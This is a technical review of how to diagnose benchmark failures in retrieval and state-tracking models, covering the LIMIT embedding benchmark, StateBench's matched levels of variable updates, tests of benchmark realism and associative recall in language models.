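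Enlarging the collection also lowers recall on ordinary text. In a preliminary experiment, S and colleagues added passages from MS MARCO to SciFact, a much smaller collection of scientific documents, and single-vector recall@10 fell by roughly 20%. Collection size therefore explains much of the failure on the full version of LIMIT, but it can't explain the errors on the small version, where the best single-vector model still misses almost half of the correct documents.

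### New queries

Search systems usually compute their document vectors once and store them. The geometric capacity of these stored vectors is the best recall that any query vector could reach. If this capacity is high but the model's recall is low, good query vectors exist but the model isn't producing them.

Wikum and colleagues estimate capacity with a ranking support vector machine, an older method for learning to rank documents:

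1. Compute the vectors of all the documents and keep them fixed.
2. Take one query and its correct answers. Subtract the vector of every irrelevant document from that of every relevant document. On LIMIT, this gives 2 × 49,998 = 99,996 difference vectors for each query.
3. Look for the shortest query vector whose dot product with every difference is at least 1. If there is one, every relevant document outscores every irrelevant document.
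4. Allow some dot products to fall short, but add a penalty in proportion to each shortfall. The method minimizes the total penalty plus half the squared length of the query vector, and Wikum and colleagues try six weights for the penalty.
5. Rank the documents with the resulting vector and calculate the recall among as many top results as there are relevant documents. On LIMIT, this is recall@2. The average over all queries is the estimated capacity.

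The earlier example with three people is small enough to solve by hand. Ada is at (0, 1), Ben at (−0.87, −0.5) and Cleo at (0.87, −0.5), and the query for apples should return Ada and Ben. Subtracting Cleo's vector from each of theirs gives (−0.87, 1.5) and (−1.73, 0). The shortest vector whose dot product with both is at least 1 is (−0.58, 0.33), which points directly away from Cleo.

When a query has no perfect vector, the method may miss the best imperfect one, so the true capacity can be higher than the estimate. Wikum and colleagues tested LIMIT, 12 datasets from BRIGHT and seven from BEIR, using document vectors from DistilBERT, a small model with 768 dimensions, and from Qwen3-Embedding-4B, which has 2,560. With either model, the estimated capacity on held-out queries was already above 95% on 17 of the 20 datasets, and on LIMIT it was 100%. The lowest estimates, 49% and 74%, came from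 TREC-COVID, where the average query has almost 500 relevant documents.

They then fine-tuned the query encoders on 70% of LIMIT's queries and left the document vectors unchanged. Qwen3-Embedding-4B scored 100% on the 700 training queries but only 6.8% on the 300 new ones. DistilBERT scored 43.9% on the training queries and 4.5% on the new ones, while GTE-ModernColBERT scored 100% and 99.8%. Qwen3-Embedding-4B's perfect training score is further evidence that its vectors are long enough, since this model had to work from the text of the queries.

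GTE-ModernColBERT has an advantage on LIMIT because it compares the tokens of the query and the document directly. The advantage disappears on BRIGHT, where relevant documents often share few words with the query. After fine-tuning, GTE-ModernColBERT's average recall on new queries was about 18%, compared with 25% for Qwen3-Embedding-4B and 15% for DistilBERT.

Wikum and colleagues conclude that encoding the query is a bigger obstacle than geometry. The capacity figures support only the part about geometry, because the method uses the correct answers to find each query vector. If each of LIMIT's 50,000 documents had a random 768-dimensional vector, a query halfway between two of them would score about 0.71 with both, and no other document would score above about 0.15. The capacity would be 100%, even though the vectors contained no information about the documents.

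A high capacity therefore rules out a geometric limit, but it doesn't show that the query encoder causes the failure. The document encoder may not have preserved information about individual items, in which case no query encoder could handle new queries. To test this, a researcher could train a simple classifier to detect one item from the document vectors and test it on documents left out of its training. LIMIT would suit this experiment because each of its padding items appears in nearly 3,000 documents.

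The fine-tuning method may also have contributed to the gap between training and new queries. Each BRIGHT dataset had only 53 to 135 training queries, and with 3,000 steps of 32 examples, the single-vector models were trained on each query at least 700 times, which encourages memorization. On FiQA, a BEIR dataset of financial questions with 5,500 training queries, fine-tuning lowered Qwen3-Embedding-4B's recall on new queries from 45.5% to 36.3%. Wikum and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up explains part of the gap and that better query encoders may exist.

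### When a good query encoder is hard to learn

Wikum and colleagues also prove that a good query encoder can exist but be practically impossible to learn with a broad class of methods. Their proof uses an artificial search task based on parity.

In this task, a query states which of P keywords are present. Each of the n documents has its own code of log₂ n bits. A hidden rule computes a code for the query. For each bit, it records whether the number of keywords present from a secret set is odd or even. A document is relevant if its code differs from the query's code in at most a few bits.

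A small neural network with one hidden layer can compute the query's code. If both codes become vectors of +1s and −1s, their dot product falls by 2 for every bit that differs, so the correct documents always rank first. The secret sets are hard to find because a guess that is wrong about just one keyword predicts the bit correctly only half the time, so a learner gets no signal that it is close.

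The theorem covers statistical-query learners, which use only averages over the training data, not individual examples. Each average is accurate to within a tolerance τ. Gradient descent on small batches qualifies under certain conditions on precision and batch size. Wikum and colleagues construct an enormous family of hidden rules, any two of which give the same code for only one query in n. They show that one average can rule out at most (n − 1)/τ² of the rules. Guessing without identifying the rule doesn't help much either, because a fixed search method can beat random recall by ε for at most k/ε² of the rules, where k is the number of relevant documents.

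With 300 keywords and 1,024 documents, for example, the family contains 2⁹⁰ rules. If the tolerance is 0.01, each average rules out at most about 10 million of them. A learner would need about 6 × 10¹⁹ averages to have at least a 50% chance, whatever the rule, of beating random recall by one percentage point. The number of averages needed grows exponentially with the number of keywords.

The theorem does not apply to a learner that can use individual examples. Each example gives a set of linear equations for the hidden rule, and Wikum and colleagues prove that 2P examples are almost always enough to solve them. In the case above, that is only 600 examples.

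Their task is also deliberately contrived, as they acknowledge. LIMIT's rule is much simpler. A document is relevant if it contains the item, and a multi-vector model learned this almost perfectly from 700 queries. The theorem shows that a task can be hard to learn even when the geometry allows a solution, but it gives no reason to think that LIMIT is in the same class of hard problems.

### Causes, tests and verdicts

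| Possible cause | Test | Result on LIMIT | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few dimensions | Fit free vectors to the answers with more than one loss | 12 dimensions are enough with InfoNCE, and close to five with the sigmoid loss | Ruled out |
| Unfamiliar data | Fine-tune on similar lists, then test on different items | Single-vector recall@2 on Atomic LIMIT rises from 2.2% to 21.7% | Part of the cause |
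| Confusing wording | Replace the items with dissimilar single-token nouns | Single-vector recall@10 rises from about 1% to 3%; multi-vector recall@2 rises from 27.4% to 96.8% | Minor for single-vector models, major for multi-vector ones |
| Collection size | Remove the documents that are never correct | Promptriever's recall@2 rises from 3.0% to 54.3% | A major cause on the full version |
| Failure on new queries | Compare capacity with recall on training queries and new ones | Qwen3-Embedding-4B has a capacity of 100% and gets 100% on training queries, but 6.8% on new ones | Well supported, though the fault may lie in the query vectors, the document vectors or the training method |

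## Adding matched levels on both sides of the limit

Researchers had to build a series of new versions of LIMIT to find out why models fail it. A benchmark author can save them much of this work by publishing matched versions of a task from the start. The versions share their wording, vocabulary and length, but a theorem rules out success on only some of them. A model that fails all of them must have some problem besides the limit. If it fails only the versions that the theorem rules out, the limit is a plausible explanation, provided the theorem holds at the sizes tested.

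Petty, Merrill and Sabharwal's *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* describes StateBench, which has matched levels on both sides of the limit. Each problem comes in four versions that look much alike but use different kinds of update.

### State tracking and the word problem

In state tracking, the order of the updates often matters. Suppose a = 1, b = 2 and c = 3. Swapping a with b and then b with c gives a = 2, b = 3 and c = 1. The same two swaps in the opposite order give a = 3, b = 1 and c = 2.

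Any sequence of updates is equivalent to one combined update. Mathematicians call the sequence a word, and finding the combined update is the word problem. The best-known case in AI research uses S₅, the set of all 120 ways to rearrange five items. Solving it is like playing a shell game with five shells and having to say where each one ends up. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) points out that many other tasks, including evaluating boolean expressions, reduce to combining rearrangements.

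The S₅ problem is easy to split into parallel work. Neighboring rearrangements can merge in pairs, so eight become four, then two, then one. This takes three rounds, and 64,000 would take 16. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the input length, and so does the depth of the circuits that define the class NC¹. Circuits in TC⁰ have a fixed depth whatever the input length, but their gates can take any number of inputs and check whether enough of them are on. A transformer also has a fixed number of layers. If its numerical precision grows logarithmically with input length, everything it can compute in one pass lies in TC⁰.

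Fixed depth is enough when order doesn't matter. To add up thousands of increments, for example, a circuit only has to count how often each increment occurs. Nobody knows a similar shortcut for S₅, and there is probably none. Barrington proved in the 1980s that any problem in NC¹ can be rewritten as an S₅ word problem, so a fixed-depth solution for all lengths would make NC¹ equal to the fixed-depth class.

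Five is the smallest number of items for which this works, because rearrangements of five items, unlike those of three or four, do not split into stages of simple counting. Mathematicians call systems that do split this way soluble. For three items, one stage tracks whether the number of swaps so far is odd or even, and the other tracks how far the items have rotated.

### How S₅ became a standard test

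State-space models carry a memory forward as they process input, so they looked better suited to state tracking than transformers. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) used S₅ to show that two prominent designs, S4 and Mamba, have much the same limit as transformers. Both lie in TC⁰, so neither can solve the S₅ problem at every length if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. The paper illustrates the problem with chess moves, swaps in Python code and five people trading coins.

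Designers of later recurrent models changed the memory update to remove this limit, and S₅ became a common test of whether they had succeeded. But S₅ is among the hardest state-tracking tasks, and models can differ on much easier ones. Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn (2024), in *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models*, found that state-space models can exactly solve tasks in which new values replace old ones, while transformers struggle with them. A benchmark with only S₅ would miss this difference.

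### Four kinds of update

StateBench's levels correspond to four things a programmer can do with a variable.

| Level | Name in algebra | Example | How to find the final value of x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write once | r-trivial | `let x = 4` | Find any assignment to x |
| Overwrite | aperiodic | `x = 2` | Find the last assignment to x |
| Self-update | soluble | `x = x + 5` | Find the last fixed value and add the later increments |
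| Swap | general finite | `x, y = y, x` | Follow the value from variable to variable |

The two easier levels differ from the two harder ones in what happens when a step is repeated. Setting x to 2 twice has the same effect as setting it once, but a second swap undoes the first. Adding 50 twice also returns a count to its starting value if the count wraps around at 100.

The order of the levels comes from a 1965 theorem by Krohn and Rhodes. They proved that any system with finitely many states can be built from three kinds of simple parts: switches that can be overwritten, counters that wrap around, and groups of rearrangements that cannot be split further. The write-once level uses a weaker switch that can change only once. The overwrite level needs only the overwritable switches, the self-update level adds counters, and the swap level allows all three kinds of parts.

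### One sequence in four versions

Petty and colleagues generate the swap version first. It mixes swaps, which go through a spare variable, with assignments of new fixed values. They then derive the other three versions by replacing assignments:

- For the self-update version, they replace each copy from another variable with the increment that gives the same result.
- For the overwrite version, they replace each copy with the value it would have copied.
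- For the write-once version, they replace every assignment with the variable's initial value.

The next table does this for an eight-step sequence from their paper. The sequence starts with a = 8, b = 11, c = 10, d = 59 and the spare variable t = 81. Additions wrap around at 100.

| Step | Swap | Self-update | Overwrite | Write once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | t = b | t = t + 30 | t = 11 | t = 81 |
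| 2 | a = 38 | a = 38 | a = 38 | a = 8 |
| 3 | t = a | t = t + 27 | t = 38 | t = 81 |
| 4 | a = c | a = a + 72 | a = 10 | a = 8 |
| 5 | c = t | c = c + 28 | c = 38 | c = 10 |
| 6 | t = d | t = t + 21 | t = 59 | t = 81 |
| 7 | d = b | d = d + 52 | d = 11 | d = 59 |
| 8 | b = t | b = b + 48 | b = 59 | b = 11 |

Steps 3 to 5 swap a and c, and steps 6 to 8 swap b and d. The first three versions end in the same state, with a = 10, b = 59, c = 38, d = 11 and t = 59. In the write-once version, no variable changes after it is first set.

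The work needed to find b varies widely between versions. In the write-once version, any line that assigns b gives 11. In the overwrite version, the last line that assigns b gives 59. In the self-update version, a reader has to add 48 to the initial 11. In the swap version, b takes its value from t, which took its value from d two steps earlier, and d started at 59.

All four versions have the same number of variables, the same number of distinct values, and assignments in the same places. But only the self-update version requires arithmetic, so a model could fail it because it adds badly. The two easier versions also have no chains of dependence, while the longest chain has about 32,000 links in the swap version and 21,000 in the self-update version.

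The paper also measures sensitivity, the share of steps at which changing a variable's value could change the final output. The median is 0.08 at both easier levels, 0.76 for self-updates and 0.75 for swaps. Self-updates and swaps are therefore the best-matched pair for testing the TC⁰ limit. A drop in accuracy between the overwrite and self-update levels could be due to the jump in sensitivity alone.

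### Lengths, formats and answers

The test set has sequences of 8 to 64,000 assignments, with 2, 4, 8 or 16 variables. The median is only 49 assignments, so readers have to look at the scores for each length separately, because an average over the whole set would mostly measure performance on short problems.

Each sequence appears in six text formats. One is plain code with integers. Four are instructions to fill spreadsheet cells, paint cubes, set the colors of status lights or move people between rooms. In the room format, swapping two people takes three sentences, because a third person first has to move to where one of them is. The sixth format is modeled on RULER, an existing test of long inputs, and has "magic numbers" scattered through unrelated prose.

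Each problem comes with the correct final state and four wrong ones, so a model can either choose an answer, with a 20% chance of guessing right, or write the final state itself.

In the printed integer-code version of the sequence above, the final values are all one too low, such as 9 for a. The spreadsheet version gives the correct values. The mistake is probably only in the printed example, because in later tests by Lee (2026), in *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, a system that reads each assignment and computes the result exactly solved all 576 integer-code problems.

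### Where the limit falls

Where the limit lies depends on which idealized model a theorem describes. "Yes" in this table means that a single model of the given class can solve every problem of that kind at every length.

| Model class | Write once | Overwrite | Self-update | Swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention, fixed precision | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ordinary attention, more precision only inside the attention step | Yes | Some | No | No |
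| Averaging hard attention, logarithmic precision | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ |
| Gated DeltaNet, standard | Yes | Yes | At least some | Unknown |
| Gated DeltaNet, extended | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In averaging hard attention, each head averages only the positions that tie for the highest score. Gated DeltaNet is a linear recurrent network. The first row also depends on how the model rounds sums. Under some standard rounding rules, a transformer with averaging hard attention can handle part of the overwrite level.

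Petty and colleagues proved the third row's result for self-updates. Their transformer counts how often each increment has occurred, finds the remainder of each count, and combines the remainders. It needs eight layers for each counter that wraps around at a prime number.

The theorem about swaps doesn't cover all of StateBench's swap problems. With two or four variables, swaps can only rearrange two or four values, and systems of such rearrangements are soluble. The spare variable does not add a fifth value, because every copy overwrites something. An idealized transformer could therefore solve these problems at any length. This allows another comparison using existing data. If the TC⁰ limit matters, transformers should do much worse with eight variables than with four, by more than the extra variables alone would explain.

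The theorem can't predict the length at which a given model will fail, because a few dozen layers might be enough for a transformer to do the 16 rounds of pairing that 64,000 updates need.

### Models trained on the task

The cleanest results come from small models trained only on StateBench. Petty and colleagues trained transformers, Gated DeltaNets and hybrids of the two, all with 275 million parameters, on sequences of 8 to 256 assignments. They then tested the models on sequences of up to 64,000 assignments, 250 times the longest training length.

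| Level | Transformers | Gated DeltaNets |
|---|---|---|
| Write once | Learn the training lengths, then degrade | Perfect up to 64,000 |
| Overwrite | Learn the training lengths, then degrade | Perfect up to 64,000 |
| Self-update | Fail beyond the training lengths | Perfect up to 64,000 |
| Swap | Do not fully learn even the training lengths | Learn the training lengths, then degrade |

Hybrids behaved much like the Gated DeltaNets. Part of this pattern fits the theory, because the swap level was the only one that transformers could not master even at lengths seen in training.

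But transformers also failed on longer write-once problems, which every idealized transformer in the theory can solve. The proof needs only one attention head that searches for the relevant line. Versions without position encodings got worse as soon as sequences exceeded the training lengths, while those with rotary encodings, a common way of marking positions, held up to roughly ten times those lengths. This failure must be due to learnability. It also affects how to interpret results on the harder levels, because a transformer that cannot extend the simplest task to longer inputs would probably fail on long swap problems even if TC⁰ and NC¹ were equal. Without the write-once level, a researcher might well have attributed failures on swap problems to the proven limit.

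The extended Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent model, can in theory represent swap tracking at every length, but the trained version performed well only up to about ten times the training lengths. The standard version degraded immediately.

Within the swap level, models also made more errors on problems with higher sensitivity, even at lengths they had trained on. Starting training with the least sensitive problems made almost no difference, except for a weak improvement in transformers with rotary encodings.

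### A limit that rounding removed

The standard Gated DeltaNet did better than expected on self-updates. An earlier theorem by Grazzi and colleagues had seemed to show that it couldn't solve some of the simplest problems at this level.

The theorem concerns how the network changes its memory. At each step, the network can erase the part of its memory that points in a chosen direction. Suppose the memory holds the numbers 3 and 7, and the direction corresponds to their difference. Full erasure removes the difference and leaves 5 and 5. The extended version can subtract twice as much, which swaps the numbers to give 7 and 3. Mathematically, the extension allows the update to have negative eigenvalues.

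The standard version cannot subtract more than the whole difference, and once that difference is erased, erasing it again changes nothing. Assuming exact multiplication, Grazzi and colleagues proved that linear recurrent networks without negative eigenvalues cannot tell whether a count is odd or even.

Petty and colleagues found a way around it that uses rounding. Take a memory of two numbers, x and y, stored in units of 1/25. Each step replaces them as follows:

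- new x = (16x + 12y) / 25
- new y = (12x + 9y) / 25

With exact arithmetic, a memory that starts at x = 9 and y = 8 moves to x = 9.6 and y = 7.2 on the first step and stays there. If each product is instead rounded to a whole number before adding, the first step gives x = 6 + 4 = 10 and y = 4 + 3 = 7. The second gives x = 6 + 3 = 9 and y = 5 + 3 = 8, which is the starting point. The memory alternates between these two states forever, so it records whether the number of steps is odd or even.

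Limited precision normally makes a model weaker, but here it lets the model do something that is impossible with exact arithmetic. The earlier theorem remains correct under its assumption of exact arithmetic, but real networks always round, so the theorem never guaranteed that they would fail. A benchmark author who had classed self-updates as impossible for these models would have predicted the wrong result.

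The construction does not show that the trained networks succeeded by rounding. It uses decimal-style units and carefully chosen numbers, while the networks use ordinary floating-point arithmetic and learned their own solution. Nobody has yet looked inside the networks to see what that solution is. The paper is also not quite consistent, since one summary sentence still describes the standard version as limited to the overwrite level.

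### Pretrained models and the effect of format

General language models did much worse than the small specialists. Petty and colleagues tested Olmo 3 (a transformer with 7 billion parameters), Olmo Hybrid (its counterpart with recurrent layers) and several smaller models. Each model chose among five answers, and the reported score comes from the best of the six formats.

Nearly all the models handled the write-once level, but the 7-billion-parameter models reached only about 90% on overwriting and got worse as inputs got longer. On swaps, every model performed at chance at every length.

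The last result is hard to attribute to architecture, because Olmo Hybrid has the extended Gated DeltaNet layers that can represent swaps and still scored no better than the transformer. Both models had trained on general text, which evidently did not teach them this skill. Olmo 3's failure is therefore weak evidence for the TC⁰ limit, although it is what one would expect from the theorem.

Wording had a large effect. Small models scored almost perfectly on write-once problems in the RULER format but were near chance when the same problems described spreadsheet cells. The 7-billion-parameter models also handled longer inputs in the RULER format. Theorems about state tracking can't explain these differences, because the underlying sequence is identical. Taking the best of six formats makes the models look stronger than they would in an average format, but it also makes bad wording an unlikely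 reason for their failure on swaps.

Earlier results had suggested this. Rezaee and colleagues tested models on swaps among three people, who traded either places in a line or objects in their hands. After a single swap, Llama 3 70B was right 82% of the time about the places and 100% of the time about the objects. Lee found a more extreme case, in which a small add-on network trained to read assignments in two StateBench formats got no final state exactly right in the spreadsheet format.

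### Frontier models, long reasoning and code

The four commercial models in the StateBench paper had to write the final state themselves, so chance accuracy is close to zero. They fell to chance on self-updates and swaps at 10,000 to 64,000 tokens, or about 700 to 4,400 assignments at the longest swap problem's rate of about 15 tokens per assignment.

The models may do well on the easier levels because those require only a search. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* reports, from experiments on everyday descriptions, that language models gather the relevant facts at the last token, after the question appears, rather than updating a state step by step as they process the text. Gathering facts this way is enough to find the latest value of a variable, but not to follow a value through thousands of swaps.

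The TC⁰ explanation also doesn't match where the models' decline begins. Self-updates are soluble, so an idealized transformer can handle them in one pass, yet the commercial models failed on them too. The decline begins where sensitivity and dependence rise sharply.

Petty and colleagues do not report whether these models could run code, how much reasoning effort they used or how many tokens they could write. Lee's tests provide some of this information. Lee used the same prompt to test three of the models on 30 problems from the public data at each harder level. The table shows how many they got right.

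| Model and level | Input tokens | Up to 16,384 output tokens | Up to 65,536, high effort | With a code tool | Model lists changes, program applies them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, self-update | 32k | 17 | – | 30 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, swap | 32k | 4 | – | 30 | 30 |
| GPT-6 Sol, self-update | 32k | 1 | 4 | 25 | 30 |
| GPT-6 Sol, swap | 32k | 0 | 1 | 27 | 30 |
| GPT-6 Luna, self-update | 16k | 1 | 2 | 25 | 30 |
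| GPT-6 Luna, swap | 16k | 2 | 2 | 24 | 29 |

Claude's low scores came largely from the output limit. On self-updates, it ran out of tokens on 13 problems and was right on all 17 that it finished. The original StateBench results for Claude could partly reflect a similar limit. But GPT-6 Sol and Luna seldom ran out of tokens, and they barely improved with four times the limit and more reasoning effort.

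The last two columns show that the models can read the assignments, since they are almost always right when they list the updates and a program combines them. Their errors without tools must therefore come mainly from combining the updates. Lee's company, Attractor Dynamics, has an interest in this method, but the code-tool results weaken the case for buying it, since ordinary code does nearly as well.

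Lee also tested pure S₅ problems, in which five people swap rooms up to 1,000 times. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol solved all five of the longest documents by reasoning alone. Opus used about 25,000 reasoning tokens per document, well above the limit in the first StateBench runs. GPT-6 Luna and three other models solved none. Five documents are a small sample, but they show that some transformers can track S₅ over 1,000 steps when they write out their work. This is consistent with the one-pass theorem.

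Qwen3.8-27B got only 3 of 100 problems right when it had to combine two rearrangements without visible reasoning, but 96 with intermediate steps. A theorem about arbitrarily long inputs can't explain a failure at length two. Lee observed that the model typically repeated the latest rearrangement instead of combining it with the one before. Someone who tested only long sequences would have seen a score near zero and could easily have blamed it on the TC⁰ limit.

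### Matching models as well as tasks

StateBench varies the task, but an experiment can also use models with opposite limits. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill and colleagues trained a transformer, a linear recurrent network and a hybrid on three small coding tasks.

In one task, the code reassigns five variables over n lines, and the model has to give the value of one of them. In another, the model has to give the bit at a given position in a stored list of m bits. The third combines them, so the model has to track a variable through the reassignments and then use its value to look up a bit.

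The results matched the theory of what each design can represent. The transformer's accuracy fell quickly on the first task as n grew but stayed perfect on the second. The recurrent network did nearly perfectly on the first task but got worse on the second as m grew. Only the hybrid remained accurate on the combined task. These results are stronger evidence than a single model's failure. Poor training or a confusing format might explain why the transformer fails at reassignment, but a general weakness in either model cannot explain why each succeeded where the other failed.

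The experiment also helps explain why Olmo Hybrid scored at chance on StateBench's swaps. The small hybrid learned to track variables when it trained on the task, so the architecture can learn to do this, but Olmo Hybrid needed training data that would teach it how.

Even direct training may not be enough. In *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking*, Shakerinava, Khavari and colleagues (2026) studied state-space models that update each number in their memory separately. They proved that such a model with k layers can track a group of rearrangements exactly when the group splits into k stages in which order does not matter. Tracking rearrangements of three items needs two layers, and no number of layers is enough for five items (the group S₅). Unlike the usual result for S₅, this proof does not depend on an unproved conjecture.

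The theorem implies that adding a second layer should turn failure on three items into success. In practice, models with several layers often failed to learn such tasks even though they could represent them. The theorem is still right about what one layer cannot do, but a two-layer model can get the same low score because it failed to learn the task. For a positive control, an author should therefore prove that a solution exists and also either show that training finds one or supply a model with weights set by hand.

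The choice of an easier task matters just as much. *Non-Commutative State Tracking with Input-Dependent Low-Rank Updates in Mamba-3* (2026) compares S₅ with addition modulo 5. Order matters for S₅ but not for addition, and S₅ has 120 possible answers while addition has five. If a model does worse on S₅, either difference could be responsible. A closer match would be tracking a rearrangement of four items together with a counter that runs from 0 to 4. Order matters in this task too, and it also has 24 × 5 = 120 states, but its group is soluble, so the task is within the TC⁰ limit.

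## Testing whether the task is realistic

Matched levels help explain why a model fails, but benchmark authors usually also claim that the failure matters outside the test. Weller and colleagues, for example, describe LIMIT as a realistic dataset. "Realistic" can mean four things, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | How LIMIT does |
|---|---|---|
| The sentences are natural | Readers can't tell the text from real documents | True of single sentences, but not of whole documents |
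| People would ask for this | Similar requests in search logs | Plausible, but untested |
| The hard structure occurs in real data | A count of how often it occurs | Much rarer in the four ordinary test sets compared with it |
| The structure costs performance there | More errors where it occurs, and fewer after a targeted fix | Not shown, though a milder structure has a measurable cost |

Weller and colleagues limited list length and query length to make the task realistic, but these limits support only the claim that someone could plausibly ask such a query. Someone with a customer database might well ask who likes quokkas, but the LIMIT paper includes no search logs to show that people do.

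### The case that users could ask for anything

The paper argues for realism mainly by pointing to the queries that existing tests leave out. Judging which documents are relevant is expensive, so test sets contain few queries. For example, QUEST's 3,357 queries cover almost none of the 7.1 × 10⁹¹ possible sets of 20 documents from its collection.

Weller and colleagues then argue that the combinations are missing for practical reasons, not because nobody could want them. QUEST's makers could have joined any other two categories with "or", and search agents now write very specific queries. If the documents contain enough detail, a query with the right operators can pick out any set of them. A good test should therefore include many combinations, as LIMIT does for a small group of documents.

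This argument shows that a high score on an ordinary test is weak evidence of performance on unusual combinations, but not that users want many of them. Most sets of 20 articles have nothing in common, and a query would have to be very long to pick one out. Suppose a search engine knows 100,000 categories and lets users join them with "and", "or" and "not". A query would need to name at least 17 categories for there to be as many possible queries as sets of 20 articles, whereas QUEST's queries name at most three.

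The number of answer sets also matters less than its size suggests, because the dimension bound depends on its logarithm. If eight billion people each made one request per second for a year, and every request had a different answer set of the same size, there would be about 2.5 × 10¹⁷ sets. With γ at 0.1, the bound requires only 17 dimensions for all of them. The true requirement could be higher, but the bound gives no reason to think that human requests are too varied for a vector with 1,000 dimensions.

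Search agents don't clearly support the argument either. Adding conditions to a query usually narrows the search, and a query with few relevant documents needs few dimensions. An agent that wants two unrelated groups of documents can run a separate search for each.

### The case that LIMIT's documents are unusual

S and colleagues grant that LIMIT's sentences are valid and even natural English, but they think real documents are seldom long lists of unrelated items. They add that relevance matrices with a high sign rank may not arise in practice. Both points are impressions, since they didn't count how often such documents or matrices occur.

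The point about documents is probably right for web pages and articles, which tend to stay on one subject. Recipes, résumés and product specifications contain long lists, but their items are usually related. Customer records are closer to LIMIT, but a company normally keeps such data in separate fields and searches them with exact filters, so an embedding model would rarely have to handle the search alone.

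If LIMIT's documents are unusual, its scores are a poor estimate of how often search fails in ordinary use, but they can still reveal a real weakness. A model that can't find one item among 48 might also miss a minor detail in a long report, but someone would have to test that on reports.

### How much do real queries overlap?

An appendix to the LIMIT paper comes closer to testing the third claim by comparing how much the answers to different queries overlap in five test sets. The overlap of two queries is the number of documents relevant to both divided by the number relevant to at least one. A query's "query strength" is the sum of its overlaps with all other queries.

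| Test set | Query pairs that share a document | Average query strength |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0% | 0 |
| HotpotQA | 0.004% | 0.11 |
| SciFact | 0.14% | 0.42 |
| FollowIR Core17 | 2.6% | 0.59 |
| LIMIT | 8.5% | 28.5 |

The appendix defines the first measure differently, as the share of *document* pairs that are relevant to a common query. For LIMIT's 46 relevant documents, that would be 97%. The printed figure of 8.5% fits the share of query pairs that have a relevant document in common, since each LIMIT query shares one with about 85 of the other 999. Two such queries have three distinct relevant documents between them and share one, which also gives the query strength of about 28.5.

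Weller and colleagues point out that FollowIR Core17, the test set closest to LIMIT, tests whether search models follow instructions. They expect more overlap in future as instructions are used more heavily. But FollowIR uses 20 Core17 questions, each with two versions of its instructions, which makes 40 queries and 780 possible pairs. If each question overlapped only with its own altered version, 20 pairs would overlap, which is 2.6% of the total and matches the reported figure. The overlap therefore probably comes from these matched versions, not from different questions that share answers.

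LIMIT's structure is very rare in these test sets. The sets may understate how common it is in real use, because annotators check only a small share of all query-document pairs and each set has few queries to compare. Only a count from search logs could settle this.

### Real questions with several distant answers

A milder version of the problem occurs in real questions. Some have several correct answers in documents that differ from one another, and a single query vector has to be close to all of them. In *Beyond Single Embeddings*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how different such documents are and how much the difference matters.

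The experiment used 827 ambiguous questions from AmbigQA and 531 questions from QAMPARI whose answers are lists, such as the countries from which the Seattle Storm basketball team drafted players. The models searched a collection of about 25 million Wikipedia passages. For each question, the researchers calculated the average distance between the vectors of its target documents, then sorted the questions into four equal groups by that distance. All four embedding models tested did worse as the distance grew, even among questions with the same number of answers.

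This pattern alone doesn't prove that one query vector is too few. The distances come from each model's own document vectors, so a model that encodes a passage poorly may place it far from the other answers and also fail to find it. An experiment by Chen and colleagues gives better evidence. They trained a model that produces several query vectors in turn, searches with each, and merges the results, then compared it with a single-vector version trained on the same data.

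On artificial data with widely separated targets, the new model found every target for every query, while the single-vector version did so for at most about a fifth of queries. On real questions, the new model improved on the single-vector scores by an average of only 4% for AmbigQA and 21% for QAMPARI. Among the third of questions with the least similar answers, the gains were 5% and 145%, respectively, though the 145% is relative to a starting score that may be very low.

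The average gains were small because the correct documents for a question were much alike. Their average similarity was 0.90 in AmbigQA and 0.86 in QAMPARI, compared with 0.77 and 0.74 for documents from different questions. Distant answers do hurt single-vector search, but most questions in these two datasets don't have them, so the artificial data would have greatly exaggerated the benefit.

The drop in performance here also has little to do with the number of dimensions, because the earlier measurements of geometric capacity showed that suitable query vectors exist for most real test queries.

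### Associative recall in ordinary text

The most thorough test of the third and fourth claims uses associative recall, the ability to repeat an association from earlier in a text. If a text contains "Hakuna Matata means no worries", a model should be able to complete "Hakuna Matata means no" when the phrase returns. Transformers can look back at the earlier phrase, while gated-convolution models, which need less compute, combine positions with filters that stay the same for every input.

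Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023), in *Zoology*, trained 17 language models of both kinds and found that the convolution models predicted text slightly worse. To find out where, they used a rule that a program could apply to millions of tokens. They counted a token as a recall case if it completed a two-token sequence that had appeared earlier in the same text and that appeared at most 1,250 times in the training data. The second condition excludes common phrases such as "of the", which a model could have memorized.

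Only 6.4% of tokens met the rule, but they accounted for 82% of the average gap. For example, a convolution model called Hyena had an average loss of 1.61 on these recall tokens, against 0.77 for a transformer of similar size, but was no worse on all other tokens. Multiplying the difference of 0.84 by 6.4% gives 0.054, which is about the whole difference in overall loss (2.45 against 2.40).

The share varies widely between models. In the main table, it is 100% for Hyena and RWKV at the smaller size, but 40% for a model with convolutions and no gating. The four smaller models average 82% and the four larger ones 76%.

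Arora and colleagues then tested the explanation by repairing the suspected weakness. They added three attention layers that acted only at tokens that had already occurred in the text to a convolution model of about 350 million parameters. The table shows perplexity, a measure of prediction error (lower is better).

| Model | Recall tokens | All tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution only | 5.98 | 11.01 |
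| With attention at random tokens | 6.17 | 12.94 |
| With attention at repeated tokens | 2.35 | 9.54 |
| Transformer | 1.98 | 9.44 |

The random-token row is a control showing that attention helped because of where it acted, not simply because the model had some. In smaller models, attention at random tokens helped somewhat, but attention at repeated tokens helped much more.

The rule for finding recall tokens is crude because it misses recall that involves synonyms and includes some repeated phrases that a model could predict without recall. Still, anyone can use it to check how common the pattern is in their own text, and the repair shows that the pattern does hurt model performance.

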